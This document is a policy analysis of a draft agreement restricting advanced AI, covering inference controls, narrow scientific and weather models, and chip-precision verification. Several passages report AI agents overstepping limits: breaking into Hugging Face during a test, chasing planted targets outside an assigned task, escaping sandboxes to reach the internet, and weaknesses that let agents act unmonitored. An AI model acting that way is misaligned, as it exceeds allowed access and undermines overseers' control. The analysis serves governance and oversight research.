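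To enforce a task limit, inspectors would have to read enough of the operator's logs, including what users asked, to see which requests belonged together. That is far more access than they would need to verify that a model's parameters are fixed. Scher and colleagues note that AI companies monitor users' requests for signs of weapons development, but consider it unclear how comprehensive that monitoring is.

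### Whether every existing model should be permitted

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that an agreement would have to control inference as well as training if a trained model could cause catastrophic harm through inference or substantially automate AI research. Their framework concentrates on training, and they expect inference controls to be more invasive. They left these controls out of the draft only because they judged the models of August 2025 too weak to require them.

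That judgement is hard to extend to the models of 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their abilities that instructed them to develop attacks on software. A rule that allowed all inference would have allowed this test.

OpenAI later simulated the evaluation and planted bait targets outside the assigned task. With its production safeguards off, GPT-5.6 Sol went after the targets in 56% of tests, and Astra in none. Based on retrospective testing, OpenAI also believes that the safeguards it used for customers at the time would have prevented the July break-in. If OpenAI's own findings are right, the same parameters can be acceptable with certain safeguards and dangerous without them, and a hash of the parameters would be identical in both cases.

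On 1 September, OpenAI placed Astra at the Critical level for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, the company's internal rules for dangerous capabilities. Astra was the first OpenAI model to receive that designation. A model qualifies if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on protected targets given only a general goal.

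Astra scored 100% on an existing test of attacks on known flaws. Because the answers might have been in its training data, OpenAI built another test from 20 more recent V8 flaws. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In trials led by experts, it also escaped a browser's protective sandbox and ran commands on the host computer. Separately, it worked out how to take full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account.

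OpenAI released Astra two days after the designation. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls Astra the most capable model the company has broadly deployed. Access to its most advanced cyber abilities was more limited.

A Critical rating does not make Astra a superintelligence, and OpenAI considers its safeguards sufficient for release. Models like Astra also help defenders. While testing the company's security, OpenAI's agents found a flaw in Brotli, a compression tool that popular web software uses, and updated versions have since been released, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Withdrawing the most capable models would deprive defenders of this help without removing the flaws.

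OpenAI's case for releasing Astra depends on controlling inference. The company restricts access, trains the model to refuse harmful requests, and runs classifiers that can stop suspicious activity. When OpenAI tested Astra with attempts to trick it, the model refused 91.5% of disallowed requests, so the access restrictions and classifiers have to catch some of the rest. An agreement that registered Astra's parameters but let operators use them however they liked would not require the safeguards OpenAI relies on to consider the model safe.

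OpenAI has also interrupted inference twice. After the July break-in, it suspended inference in its research clusters wherever frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how staff restored a limited way to run code and then reviewed each workload before it could resume. New monitors examine the model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to more thorough automated investigators. If staff cannot show within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

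Monitoring requires additional computation equal to roughly 20% of the inference it covers. In the facility with 1,000 H100s, it would reduce daily output from 61 billion tokens to about 51 billion. This reduction is substantial but hardly prohibitive, which weakens the objection that controls on inference would make permitted use uneconomic.

In September, a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI paused training and tool-using inference for its most capable models. The company resumed reinforcement learning and internal inference on 1 October, after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Before restarting, it had teams of agents attack its research environments, and it repaired the flaws that let them escape their sandboxes and reach the live internet. It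 also barred internet access for frontier training, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*.

OpenAI itself decided to restart. Three weeks later, the outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported several more weaknesses from a pilot review earlier in the year. One of them could have let agents take hundreds of actions unmonitored. According to The Straits Times, OpenAI said it had patched everything affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the repairs. Under Article VII(3) of the MIRI draft, the Technical Body would have to judge whether such assurances were enough to let the chips run. It would also have to consider whether a model that can break out of a sandbox could tamper with the inspectors' monitoring software.

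A register could deal with this by sorting models into tiers. Models without dangerous abilities could run freely, while models like Astra could run only with monitoring and restricted tools, or not at all. Inspectors can test a model that already exists, so they would not have to predict its abilities before training. They would need to give it good agent software and a large amount of inference compute, since a model that shows no dangerous abilities in a small test might show them with 10,000 times the computation.

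The draft does not quite provide for this. Article XIII lets the Technical Body require evaluations of models from declared training within the agreement's limits, but models that predate the agreement do not fit that description. The Technical Body would need an explicit power to test old models and remove them from the register.

Removing a model would work best where its developer still controls every copy. Customers use Astra through OpenAI's services, for example, so inspectors would know which operator to deal with. Removal would do little about downloaded models, since anyone with two H100s could keep running a model with 70 billion parameters. The later an agreement took effect, the more capable those downloaded models would probably be.

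## Training and running narrow scientific models

Aguirre and the MIRI draft would both let scientists keep training new models, as long as those models are narrow. A narrow model handles one class of task and lacks general reasoning or language ability. The draft doesn't define "narrow", so inspectors would need their own test.

### Four ways to define a narrow model

An inspector could look at a model's training data, its inputs and outputs, the abilities it shows outside its field, or how easily someone could adapt it to other work.

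Of these, only the training data lets inspectors judge much about a model before a run begins. For runs above 10^22 FLOP, the MIRI draft requires operators to submit their training code and give the Coalition Technical Body's staff supervised access to all the data. A model trained only on protein sequences will not learn any history or law. But a model can learn many tasks from one kind of data. Evo 2, from the Arc Institute in California, was trained on DNA alone. *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* reports that the model predicts the effects of mutations on DNA, RNA and proteins and writes sequences as long as a small genome, without special training for any of this. The paper describes the aim as "generalist capabilities". *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) reserves "task-specific" for models that developers train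 to reproduce known answers to a set task. That would include AlphaFold, which was trained on measured protein structures, but not Evo 2, even after fine-tuning for a single job.

A model's inputs and outputs are the easiest things to check. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) presume that a model is general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate language, or images or video from text. The Commission singles out language because models can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason. A chess or weather model trained with 10^24 FLOP falls outside the definition because it generates none of these outputs. A speech transcriber trained with the same compute meets both conditions because it produces text, but the Commission exempts it if transcribing is all it can do well. The guidelines are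 not binding, but they account for generality more than most legal definitions do. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that legal definitions mostly describe what a model produces and that few capture generality. Singapore's framework classifies models by type of output alone, so it includes a small generative tool and leaves out a general model that generates no content.

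Tests of unrelated abilities are more directly relevant to a ban. The draft lets the Technical Body request copies of a model during a monitored run and pause the run if they show worrying abilities. These tests are most informative for models that handle language or code, since a protein model would fail a history exam just because it cannot read the questions. The inspector must also decide how different two tasks must be to count as distinct. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) counts an AI as general-purpose if it performs a wide range of distinct tasks within one domain, such as structural biology. Evo 2 probably meets that standard but probably does not count as general-purpose under the Commission's guidelines. The Commission's standard seems better suited to a ban on superintelligence, because breadth within biology does not give a model the ability to plan or persuade.

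A model can also have abilities that appear only after further training. To test for these, an inspector could give the model and an untrained model of the same size the same fixed amount of training on unrelated tasks. If the first model learned much faster, it would be less narrow than it looked. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) proposes a different standard, under which a system is narrow if people have to adapt it whenever its circumstances change. Most large language models are narrow in this sense, because engineers keep adjusting them with prompts, retrieval and fine-tuning. This standard would be a poor entry test for an inspected facility, since it would admit almost everything the ban is meant to stop.

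No single criterion is enough, but inspectors can apply the criteria in sequence. They could clear most scientific models quickly by checking inputs and outputs, then use the more demanding tests only for models that produce language or code and for very large runs.

### How much computation scientific models use

Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* covers 1,196 biology models released since September 2024. Most have between tens of millions and a few billion parameters. Compute estimates exist for only a small subset, and those range from 10^17 to 10^24 FLOP.

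The training compute figures in the table below come from several kinds of sources. *Simulating 500 million years of evolution with a language model* (2024) gives an exact count for ESM3, a protein model from the company EvolutionaryScale. A model card reproduced on AlphaNeural's *ESMC 6B* page gives one for a successor to ESM3. Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* puts the protein model xTrimoPGLM-100B at 6 × 10^23 operations. *ProtModernBERT* (2026) gives figures for two older protein models, ESM2-150M and ProtBERT, and *dnaHNet* (2026) lists the size of each run in a comparison of genomic models.

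For HyenaDNA and Geneformer, the table shows the most that their hardware could have done at full speed, based on the chips and training times in *Large Language Models in Bioinformatics* (2025). Geneformer, which learns from the activity of genes in single cells, used twelve NVIDIA V100 chips for about three days:

12 chips × 1.25 × 10^14 FLOP/s × 259,200 seconds = 3.9 × 10^20 FLOP

The larger version of Evo 2 has 40 billion parameters and trained on 9.3 trillion tokens, each a single letter of DNA. The usual rule of six operations per parameter per token gives:

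6 × (4 × 10^10) × (9.3 × 10^12) = 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP

| System | Field | Training computation (FLOP) | Position in the MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| HyenaDNA | Genomics | At most 1.5 × 10^18 | Below 10^22 |
| dnaHNet, largest run compared | Genomics | 6.4 × 10^19 | Below 10^22 |
| Geneformer | Gene activity | At most 3.9 × 10^20 | Below 10^22 |
| ESM2-150M | Proteins | About 10^21 | Below 10^22 |
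| ProtBERT | Proteins | 6.0 × 10^21 | Below 10^22 |
| AlphaFold | Protein structure | 2 × 10^20 to 1.5 × 10^22 | Below or just above 10^22 |
| Evo 2, 7 billion parameters | Genomics | 1.0 × 10^23 | Needs approval |
| ESMC 6B | Proteins | 2.4 × 10^23 | Needs approval |
| xTrimoPGLM-100B | Proteins | 6 × 10^23 | Needs approval |
| ESM3, 98 billion parameters | Proteins | 1.07 × 10^24 | Above 10^24 |
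| Evo 2, 40 billion parameters | Genomics | 2.2 × 10^24 | Above 10^24 |
| Chemistry and materials models | Molecules, crystals | No reliable counts for individual models | Uncertain |

The range for AlphaFold is wide because two comparisons give different estimates. Aguirre puts AlphaFold's computation at a hundred-thousandth of GPT-4's, which implies about 2 × 10^20 FLOP if GPT-4 used 2 × 10^25, as is commonly estimated. Asimov Press' *Evo 2 Can Design Entire Genomes* says Evo 2 used about 150 times as much computation as AlphaFold, which implies 1.5 × 10^22 FLOP for AlphaFold. The comparisons may refer to different versions of AlphaFold.

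A chemistry or materials laboratory's hardware gives a rough estimate of how much computation it can perform. Training the protein model ProstT5 took ten days on eight A100 chips. A laboratory that ran the same chips for ten days could perform at most 2.2 × 10^21 FLOP, and would need more than four times as long to reach the Monitored Threshold.

### Whether ESM3 and Evo 2 would need a carve-out

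Both models exceed the Strict Threshold, ESM3 by 7% and the larger Evo 2 by a factor of about 2.2. The estimate for Evo 2 is approximate because it uses a rule made for transformers, and Evo 2 has a different design. But it agrees well with Asimov Press, which puts Evo 2 at about twice ESM3's computation.

The draft would not stop anyone from running the existing copies, but training another model of this size after the agreement took effect would require a carve-out. Drug design might count as medical technology, but basic research on genomes would have to qualify as another activity that the Director-General considers safe.

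Protein modelling might lose little without a carve-out. Training ESM3 for 7% less time would have kept it under the limit. In 2026 the non-profit research organisation Biohub released ESMC and ESMFold2, which predicts and designs protein structures. Biohub calls the system state of the art. Training ESMC 6B took less than a quarter of the computation used for ESM3. ESMFold2 adds newly trained components to ESMC, whose own parameters stay frozen. The draft does not make clear whether this would count as training a new model or as post-training an existing one, for which the limit is lower.

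Models between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need no exemption, but their developers would have to show inspectors all their data, which could include patients' genomes or a drug company's unpublished compounds. The draft requires logs of who looked at the data and forbids inspectors from taking any of it away. It is unclear whether these rules would reassure a company that suspects inspectors of helping a foreign competitor.

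The Whitelist could also cause delay. Evo 2 uses a new architecture that, according to Brixi and colleagues, processes data up to three times as fast as an optimised transformer on very long sequences. Under the draft, they would have needed approval for the architecture before using it at this scale, and Article VIII might restrict it if it also made general models cheaper to train.

These limits would affect more projects over time. Epoch AI estimates that the computation used for the largest specialised protein models, such as AlphaFold, has recently grown by a factor of 2.2 a year. At that rate, successors to a model at the Monitored Threshold would reach the Strict Threshold in about six years. The growth rate is very uncertain, with a plausible range from a factor of 1.1 to 7.4 a year.

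### Four hard cases

Suppose a chemistry group downloads a general language model with 70 billion parameters and trains it on records of chemical reactions. The purpose is narrow, but the model fails all four tests because most of its training data was general text, it produces language, it keeps all its earlier abilities, and a user can switch it to another task with a new prompt. The draft would still allow the project, up to the post-training limit of 10^23 FLOP, which is enough to train a model of this size on about 240 billion tokens.

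The EU is much more lenient. Under the European Commission's *General FAQ*, someone who modifies a general-purpose model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation. If the original took 6 × 10^24 FLOP, like the model in the hospital example, the threshold is 2 × 10^24 FLOP, twenty times the MIRI limit.

A theorem prover writes mathematical proofs in a formal language that a computer can check. Its data and outputs may be purely mathematical, but proof languages are often programming languages too, and the European Commission counts code as text. Skill at long chains of deduction might also carry over to software or planning. An inspector could test for this by giving the prover ordinary programming tasks, ideally after a little further training, since it might fail at first only because the format is unfamiliar. The draft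 lets the United States and China place auditors inside projects that are hard to distinguish from restricted research, and a large theorem prover seems a good candidate for such auditing.

A self-driving system takes in camera images and puts out steering and braking commands, so it easily passes the input and output test. It is less clearly narrow by the standard of *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, because a car that gets around an unmarked road closure is doing the adapting itself. Inspectors might check how quickly the model learns to control a different machine, such as a warehouse robot. This check would matter more for self-driving systems than for most protein models, since an exemption could allow a very large training run. A self-driving system built on a language model would have the same problems as the chemistry group's model.

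The laboratory agent is a language model that plans experiments, sends protein sequences to a structure predictor, reads the results and decides what to try next. Each of its tools is narrow, and the training thresholds do not apply because nobody trains anything. Classifying the agent by its purpose would not help much. *A Case for Specialisation in Non-Human Entities* (2025) points out that the same system can look very general or very specific depending on how closely one describes its use, and that even an organisation with one specialised product has to handle accounting, sales and staff. An automated laboratory would similarly need to write code, order supplies and summarise papers. It makes more sense to classify the agent by its most general component, the language model, and apply the rules for running existing models. The structure predictor could still count as a narrow model.

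### The argument from scientific benefit

Supporters of a ban can argue that narrow models would preserve most of what AI offers science without the danger. That argument depends on four premises:

1. Narrow models produce most of AI's scientific benefit.
2. Scientists can train good ones within the agreement's limits.
3. Narrow models do not bring superintelligence materially closer.
4. Inspectors can tell them apart from general models.

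Narrow models have produced substantial benefits. *AI for Biologists* (2026) describes how researchers used Geneformer to simulate switching genes off and identified possible treatment targets for a heart muscle disease. Experiments then supported some of these targets. Geneformer needed at most a twenty-fifth of the computation at the Monitored Threshold. EvolutionaryScale's *ESM3* reports that the company used its model to design a new fluorescent protein. Its scientists tested 96 designs and found one that glowed faintly, then tested 96 more based on it. One of these was about as bright as natural fluorescent proteins, although its sequence was only 58% similar to the closest known one. Tamarind Bio's *ESMFold2 and ESM-C* reports a 70% success rate for small proteins designed by ESMFold2 to attach to a target, but Tamarind offers the model on its own platform, so independent results would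 be stronger evidence.

None of this shows that narrow models produce most of the benefit, and general models now do a lot of scientific work themselves. For example, Epoch AI used them in its survey of biology models. Its staff searched for papers and found about 34,000 candidates, then used one general language model to screen the abstracts and another to extract details from the papers that passed. A protein model could not have done either task. People reviewed 72 notable models and every reported safeguard, but AI alone annotated the other 1,124 entries. The survey also includes a category for research agents that operate biological tools.

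Often no narrow alternative to a general model exists. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), which is about policing, recommends narrow tools wherever they are viable because developers know how to test them, but acknowledges that in many cases the data do not exist, the task is too new or development costs too much. Scientists probably face the same obstacles regularly, since much research concerns questions for which nobody has collected a training set.

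The MIRI draft partly answers this objection by allowing existing general models to stay in use. Biologists could still use them to summarise papers and write code, though they would not get the new models that companies would otherwise have built. It is more plausible that narrow models and today's general models together can deliver most of the benefit than that narrow models can do so alone. But supporters of continued development expect much larger benefits from future general models, and the record of past models cannot show whether they are right.

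Researchers also disagree about how much the training limits would hold science back. Epoch AI thinks biological AI is limited mainly by the quantity and quality of data. Alex Rives, who led the development of ESM3 and is now head of science at Biohub, takes a different view. The introduction to Latent Space's interview with him, *ESM*, describes how the abilities of protein models grow predictably with computation. EvolutionaryScale likewise found that larger versions of ESM3 solved harder design problems.

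The evidence from genomics is less favourable to large models. *Entropy, Disagreement, and the Limits of Foundation Models in Genomics* (2026) notes that small models trained for one task often outperform large genomic models, and suggests that the DNA around a missing piece contains too little information to predict that piece well. *Beyond the Black Box* compared several models on 39 variants of a gene linked to a blood vessel disease. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the specialised AlphaMissense scored 0.935 and the smaller version of Evo 2 scored 0.708. The sample is small and covers only one gene, so the gap may not hold in general.

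Better methods can improve a model more than extra computation does. *dnaHNet* tested how well models predict the effects of mutations on proteins. Its new design achieved a correlation of 0.26 with laboratory measurements after 8 × 10^18 FLOP, while a standard transformer reached 0.16 after ten times as much computation. Restrictions on new methods could therefore hinder biology research more than a cap on computation would.

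The premise about danger is fairly sound for the models themselves. *AI for Biologists* concludes that they capture statistical patterns rather than the physical mechanisms behind them. A protein model can predict which parts of a folded protein will touch without representing the forces that fold it, so it is unlikely to lead to a general reasoner. But a narrow model can still help people build one. For example, a materials model could pass all four tests of narrowness and still find a better way to manufacture AI chips, which is the kind of advance Article VIII restricts.

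Geneformer and ESMC should be easy to distinguish from general models because they have no language ability. Theorem provers would be hard to distinguish, as would scientific models built on language models, and these may include some of the most useful future tools.

### Biological misuse as a separate ground for restriction

A narrow model can be far from superintelligence and still help someone design a dangerous virus or toxin. For example, a model trained only on virus genomes would pass the training-data test more clearly than Evo 2 does, but it would be more worrying.

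Evo 2's developers left the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants, out of its training data. Brixi and colleagues found that the model performed poorly on these sequences, and that its scores did not correlate with the measured fitness of proteins from viruses that infect people. *The time window before biological AI spreads* concludes that the choice of data shapes what a model can do, and warns that outsiders cannot easily evaluate models trained on secret or proprietary data. The right to see training data under the MIRI draft would help, but it covers only runs above 10^22 FLOP.

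Few developers take such precautions. Epoch AI found documented safeguards for 3.2% of the models it surveyed and risk assessments for 2.5%. Safeguards were documented for 95% of the frontier language models, compared with 1.4% of the other biological models. Many of the latter may pose little risk, so the low figure does not prove widespread negligence. Epoch AI did not test whether the safeguards work, and it notes that someone who downloads a model can undo some of them with further training. About 23% of the models surveyed are available for download.

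Governments have occasionally set separate thresholds for biology. The revoked American executive order also required developers to report models trained mainly on biological sequences above 10^23 FLOP, a thousandth of its threshold for general models. xTrimoPGLM-100B exceeded the biological threshold, but most biological models fall far below it. The European Commission's test for general-purpose models would also not cover many of them, because they do not generate language. *The time window before biological AI spreads* recommends evaluating dual-use models during an embargo, before their developers release them widely.

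An agreement could require such an evaluation before granting a carve-out or approving a run. The draft does not specify whether the Director-General's judgement of what is safe covers biological misuse. Even if evaluations were required, inspectors would see only a small part of the field, because anyone can train a model the size of Geneformer on a few chips outside an inspected facility. States would need other controls for those models, including checks at the companies that make DNA to order. According to EvolutionaryScale, these companies already use frameworks for managing risk.

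## Weather forecasting and physical simulation

Weather forecasters use both narrow AI models and older programs that involve no training. An agreement would probably permit both, but they raise different problems for inspectors.

### Numerical and learned forecasts

A numerical forecast divides the atmosphere into a grid and uses the equations of motion, heat and moisture to compute how conditions at each point change over a short interval. It repeats the calculation until it reaches the end of the forecast period. The Integrated Forecasting System (IFS) of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) works this way. According to *MAUSAM* (2025), an assessment of forecasts for the South Asian monsoon, the main IFS forecast in 2022 covered ten days at a resolution of 9 kilometres. ECMWF also ran an ensemble of 50 coarser forecasts, whose spread indicates how uncertain the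 forecast is.

A learned model is a neural network trained on decades of past weather. ECMWF's model, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), takes the current state of the atmosphere and the state six hours earlier, and predicts the state six hours ahead. It then feeds that prediction back in, so forty steps make a ten-day forecast. Lang, Alexe and colleagues (2024) report in *AIFS* that this takes about two and a half minutes on one A100, an older NVIDIA chip, while a physics-based forecast needs on the order of 1,000 ordinary processors. *Beyond Resolution* (2025) puts the energy saving at a factor of about 1,000.

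The learned forecasts are also more accurate on most measures. In tests on 2022 weather, AIFS improved on many IFS scores by around 10%. It predicted tropical cyclone tracks better but underestimated the cyclones' strength. It also blurred small details at longer range, and its rainfall results were mixed.

Google DeepMind's GenCast produces ensembles of 15-day forecasts, and each forecast takes eight minutes on one of Google's TPU chips (Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, *GenCast*, 2023). In the paper's test on 2019 weather, GenCast did better than ECMWF's numerical ensemble on 97.4% of 1,320 combinations of weather variable, altitude and forecast range. ECMWF halved the grid spacing of its ensemble in 2023, so GenCast's lead over the present system may be smaller.

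Google's earlier GraphCast makes single forecasts, and Lang and colleagues found its skill close to that of AIFS. In *Scaling Laws of Global Weather Models* (2026), Yu, Huang and colleagues retrained GraphCast, Microsoft's Aurora and three other models on the same data. GraphCast had the lowest error after 30 terabytes of training data, but Aurora had the lowest after 100.

ECMWF now runs both a physics-based forecasting system, the IFS, and an AI system, AIFS. It made AIFS operational in February 2025 and added an AI ensemble of 51 forecasts that July, to run alongside the IFS (ECMWF, 2025). On 12 May 2026, it launched new versions of both systems and stopped running outside models such as GraphCast and Aurora (ECMWF, 2026).

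Learned weather models still depend on numerical ones. They train mostly on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that ECMWF produces with a numerical model, and ECMWF's learned model, AIFS, takes its starting conditions from its numerical one, the IFS. When the IFS changed in 2026, ECMWF had to adapt AIFS to it. ECMWF's *Adapting the AIFS for 50r1* reports that fine-tuning on data from the new version improved the forecasts. If an agreement allowed only inference on unchanged models, AI forecasts would therefore get worse as the systems they depend on changed.

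### Which weather models would need approval

The first high-resolution AIFS took 64 A100s about a week to train. An A100 has a peak FP16 speed of 312 trillion FLOP/s, so the run used at most:

64 chips × 3.12 × 10^14 FLOP/s × 604,800 seconds = 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP

At the 50% utilisation that the MIRI draft assumes, the figure is 6 × 10^21 FLOP, below the Monitored Threshold. *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (Moldovan, Pinnington and colleagues, 2025) reports a shorter training time of about three days. The set-up it describes again implies 64 chips, which gives at most 5.2 × 10^21 FLOP.

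*GraphCast* (2022) reports about four weeks of training on 32 TPUs. If these were TPU v4s, which peak at 275 trillion FLOP/s each, training used at most 2.1 × 10^22 FLOP. Yu and colleagues found that GraphCast leaves much of its hardware idle, so the actual total is probably below 10^22 FLOP.

| System | Type | Hardware for one forecast | Training computation (FLOP) | Position in the MIRI draft |
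|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFS | Numerical | About 1,000 ordinary processors | None | Training limits do not apply |
| AIFS, 2024 version | Learned | One A100 for 2.5 minutes | At most 1.2 × 10^22 | Probably below 10^22 |
| AIFS 1.1 | Learned | One A100 for 2.5 minutes | At most 5.2 × 10^21 | Below 10^22 |
| GraphCast | Learned | One chip for a few minutes | At most 2.1 × 10^22 | Probably below 10^22 |
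| GenCast | Learned | One TPU for 8 minutes | Uncertain | Uncertain |
| Aurora | Learned | One chip for a few minutes | Uncertain | Uncertain |

Aurora has 1.3 billion parameters, 35 times as many as GraphCast, and could be above or below the threshold for approval. A model would need approval if training it took 64 A100s more than about 12 days at half their peak speed.

Updating AIFS takes much less compute than training it. Version 1.1 was trained for 260,000 single-forecast steps, then fine-tuned for about 7,900 steps of one to twelve successive forecasts each. Fine-tuning therefore took roughly a sixth of the total compute, or less than 10^21 FLOP. Under the draft, it would count as post-training of an old model, and it is far below the limit of 10^23 FLOP.

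Daily use takes even less compute. If each forecast in the AI ensemble takes as long as the single forecast, one A100 could produce all 51 in a little over two hours. A national weather service could do this without an inspected facility.

Research on these models is more likely to need approval than the models themselves. Yu and colleagues used more than 430,000 GPU-hours to train many versions of their five models. On A100s at full speed, that would be 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP. The draft's definition of a training run includes "large-scale hyperparameter searches that update parameters", so inspectors might count part of such a study as a single run. Yu and colleagues also found that a tenfold increase in training data cut Aurora's error by a factor of up to 3.2, which gives forecasters a reason to train for longer. The draft's examples of carve-outs do not include weather forecasting, so a forecaster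 who wanted to pass 10^24 FLOP would depend on the Director-General's judgement, as would the developers of a large genome model.

### Numerical precision as a test

Simulation looks much easier to permit. A program that solves equations has no parameters to optimise, so it doesn't approach a training threshold however long it runs. Some simulations could still be restricted research under Article VIII, such as simulating a transistor to design a better AI chip. But most simulations, such as those of storms, aircraft wings or earthquakes, have no obvious connection with superintelligence.

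Many of the machines that run weather forecasts and physical simulations could also train an AI model. Scher and colleagues list "every supercomputer" among their examples of covered chip clusters. They measure computing capacity by multiplying speed by the number of bits in each operation, so their threshold of 16 H100-equivalents corresponds to about 4,000 trillion 64-bit operations a second. Inspectors would need a way to confirm that a computer above that threshold was simulating weather.

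Article VII(4)(c) of the draft lets the Coalition Technical Body restrict the numerical precision of chip operations "in order to differentiate AI from non-AI workloads". Much scientific software uses FP64, a 64-bit format that keeps about 16 significant decimal digits. AI developers mostly use formats of 16 bits or fewer, and FP16 keeps only about three digits.

A simulation may need higher precision because it adds up many tiny changes. In FP16, adding 0.0001 to 1 gives exactly 1, because the format has no number between 1 and about 1.001. A quantity that should double from 1 to 2 over 10,000 such steps would stay at 1. Neural networks tolerate this rounding much better, especially since developers keep a few sensitive steps at higher precision.

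The Technical Body could therefore require a simulation centre to switch off low-precision arithmetic. This would slow AI work considerably but not prevent it, because neural networks can also run in FP64. According to *Nvidia and fp64?*, a discussion on NVIDIA's developer forum, an H100 performs up to 67 trillion FP64 operations a second on its matrix units, the circuits that multiply whole blocks of numbers at once. That is about a fifteenth of its FP16 speed. At full speed, 1,000 H100s would reach the Strict Threshold in 12 days in FP16 and 173 days in FP64. With 100,000 H100s, a data centre would reach it in less than two days even in FP64.

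The restriction would also inconvenience weather centres. AIFS trains in mixed precision, so a centre could not efficiently update it on the same machines that run its simulations. Some parts of a numerical forecast also need fewer than 64 bits. NVIDIA reports that ecTrans, a software library for weather forecasting, can use 16-bit units to perform 32-bit matrix multiplication 2.4 times as fast as native 32-bit arithmetic, with at least equal accuracy.

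### Emulating 64-bit arithmetic on AI hardware

The ecTrans result depends on emulation, in which a chip combines many low-precision operations into one precise result. The leading method for emulating 64-bit matrix multiplication is the Ozaki scheme, which Katsuhisa Ozaki and colleagues proposed in 2012. It splits each number into short slices, multiplies the slices separately, and adds the scaled products.

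Suppose a chip can multiply only two-digit numbers, and a scientist needs 1234 × 4321 + 5678 × 8765. This is one entry in the product of two matrices. The program splits each number into its first two digits and its last two, so 1234 becomes 12 and 34. Then it performs four easier calculations:

- First halves with first halves: 12 × 43 + 56 × 87 = 5,388
- First halves with last halves: 12 × 21 + 56 × 65 = 3,892
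- Last halves with first halves: 34 × 43 + 78 × 87 = 8,248
- Last halves with last halves: 34 × 21 + 78 × 65 = 5,784

Each "first half" stands for hundreds, so the program multiplies the first result by 10,000 and the middle two by 100:

53,880,000 + 389,200 + 824,800 + 5,784 = 55,099,784

This is the exact answer, although the chip never multiplied a number longer than two digits. It had to store longer sums, as AI chips also do, because their matrix units add products at a higher precision than they use for multiplication.

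Real chips split numbers by binary digits. NVIDIA's 32-bit emulation splits each number into three 16-bit pieces and performs nine matrix multiplications (Bayraktar 2025, slides). FP64 numbers have 53 significant bits, so at seven bits per slice, each number needs eight slices and a full calculation takes 64 multiplications, although a program can skip those that hardly affect the result. A second version of the scheme uses remainders after division instead of slices and needs fewer multiplications.

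This can still be faster than using a chip's own 64-bit circuits, because AI chips have so much low-precision capacity. Mukunoki (2025), in *DGEMM without FP64 Arithmetic*, notes that the Ozaki scheme has outperformed FP64 hardware on chips with fast 8-bit integer units. He adapts the scheme to FP8 and replaces the remaining 64-bit steps with integer arithmetic, so the calculation uses no FP64 hardware. *DGEMM with Ozaki Scheme I/II on FP4 Tensor Cores* (2026) shows that even 4-bit units can reproduce the 8-bit integer multiplications that the scheme can run on.

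Chip makers have an incentive to emulate 64-bit arithmetic in software, because chip space used for 64-bit circuits is unavailable for AI. Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist, writes that NVIDIA's B300 has "essentially no FP64 performance". TechBriefly's *nvidia rubin gpus 200 teraflops fp64 from software emulation* (2026) reports that the newer Rubin chip reaches 200 trillion FP64 operations a second through emulation. AMD's MI300X, by contrast, has strong 64-bit hardware.

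| Chip | FP64 matrix operations (trillion a second) | Method |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA H100 | 67 | 64-bit hardware |
| AMD MI300X | 163 | 64-bit hardware |
| NVIDIA B300 | Close to none | 64-bit hardware |
| NVIDIA Rubin | 200 | Emulation |

Emulation speeds up matrix multiplication, which is only part of most simulations, so the simulation as a whole speeds up by less. In NVIDIA's tests, the materials program Quantum Espresso ran 1.5 times as fast overall on one of the company's server chips, with results consistent to 12 significant digits. A weather model that spends most of its time moving data in and out of memory might gain very little.

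### What emulation means for a precision rule

If inspectors banned low-precision operations at simulation centres, scientists could no longer use them to emulate 64-bit arithmetic. They could still use H100s or AMD chips, but a laboratory that had bought B300s would have almost no usable 64-bit capacity. The ban would disrupt more simulation work as laboratories replaced their older hardware.

If inspectors allowed low-precision operations so that simulations could emulate high-precision arithmetic, they could no longer use precision to tell simulation from AI, because the matrix units would multiply 8-bit numbers in both cases. An inspector could look for the sequence of operations in the Ozaki scheme, in which a program multiplies many slices of the same two matrices and then combines the results, but would have to inspect the software or monitor the chip closely to find it. An operator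 could also imitate the sequence while training a model.

One compromise is to lock the chip so that outside programs could reach its matrix units only through an approved emulation library. The library would accept 64-bit matrices and return 64-bit results, and nobody could use the faster 8-bit operations directly. That would slow training by about as much as removing the low-precision circuits. But a Rubin chip with this lock would still perform 200 trillion operations a second, about a fifth of the FP16 speed of an H100. At full speed, a thousand of them would reach the Strict Threshold in 58 days. The lock would also have to withstand an owner with years of physical access to the chip.

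A precision rule therefore seems more useful for slowing AI training than for identifying workloads, and limits on chip speed or on the links between chips might slow training more directly. Inspectors would probably do better to check the hardware first. Ordinary processors without large matrix units can run a numerical forecast but are slow at training AI, and an inspector can verify a processor's type without reading any code. Article VII(5) lets the Technical Body adjust verification to how likely a cluster is to be used for AI, so a weather centre that uses these processors could receive lighter inspections. It could run its AI models on a few separate chips.

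### Simulating nuclear weapons

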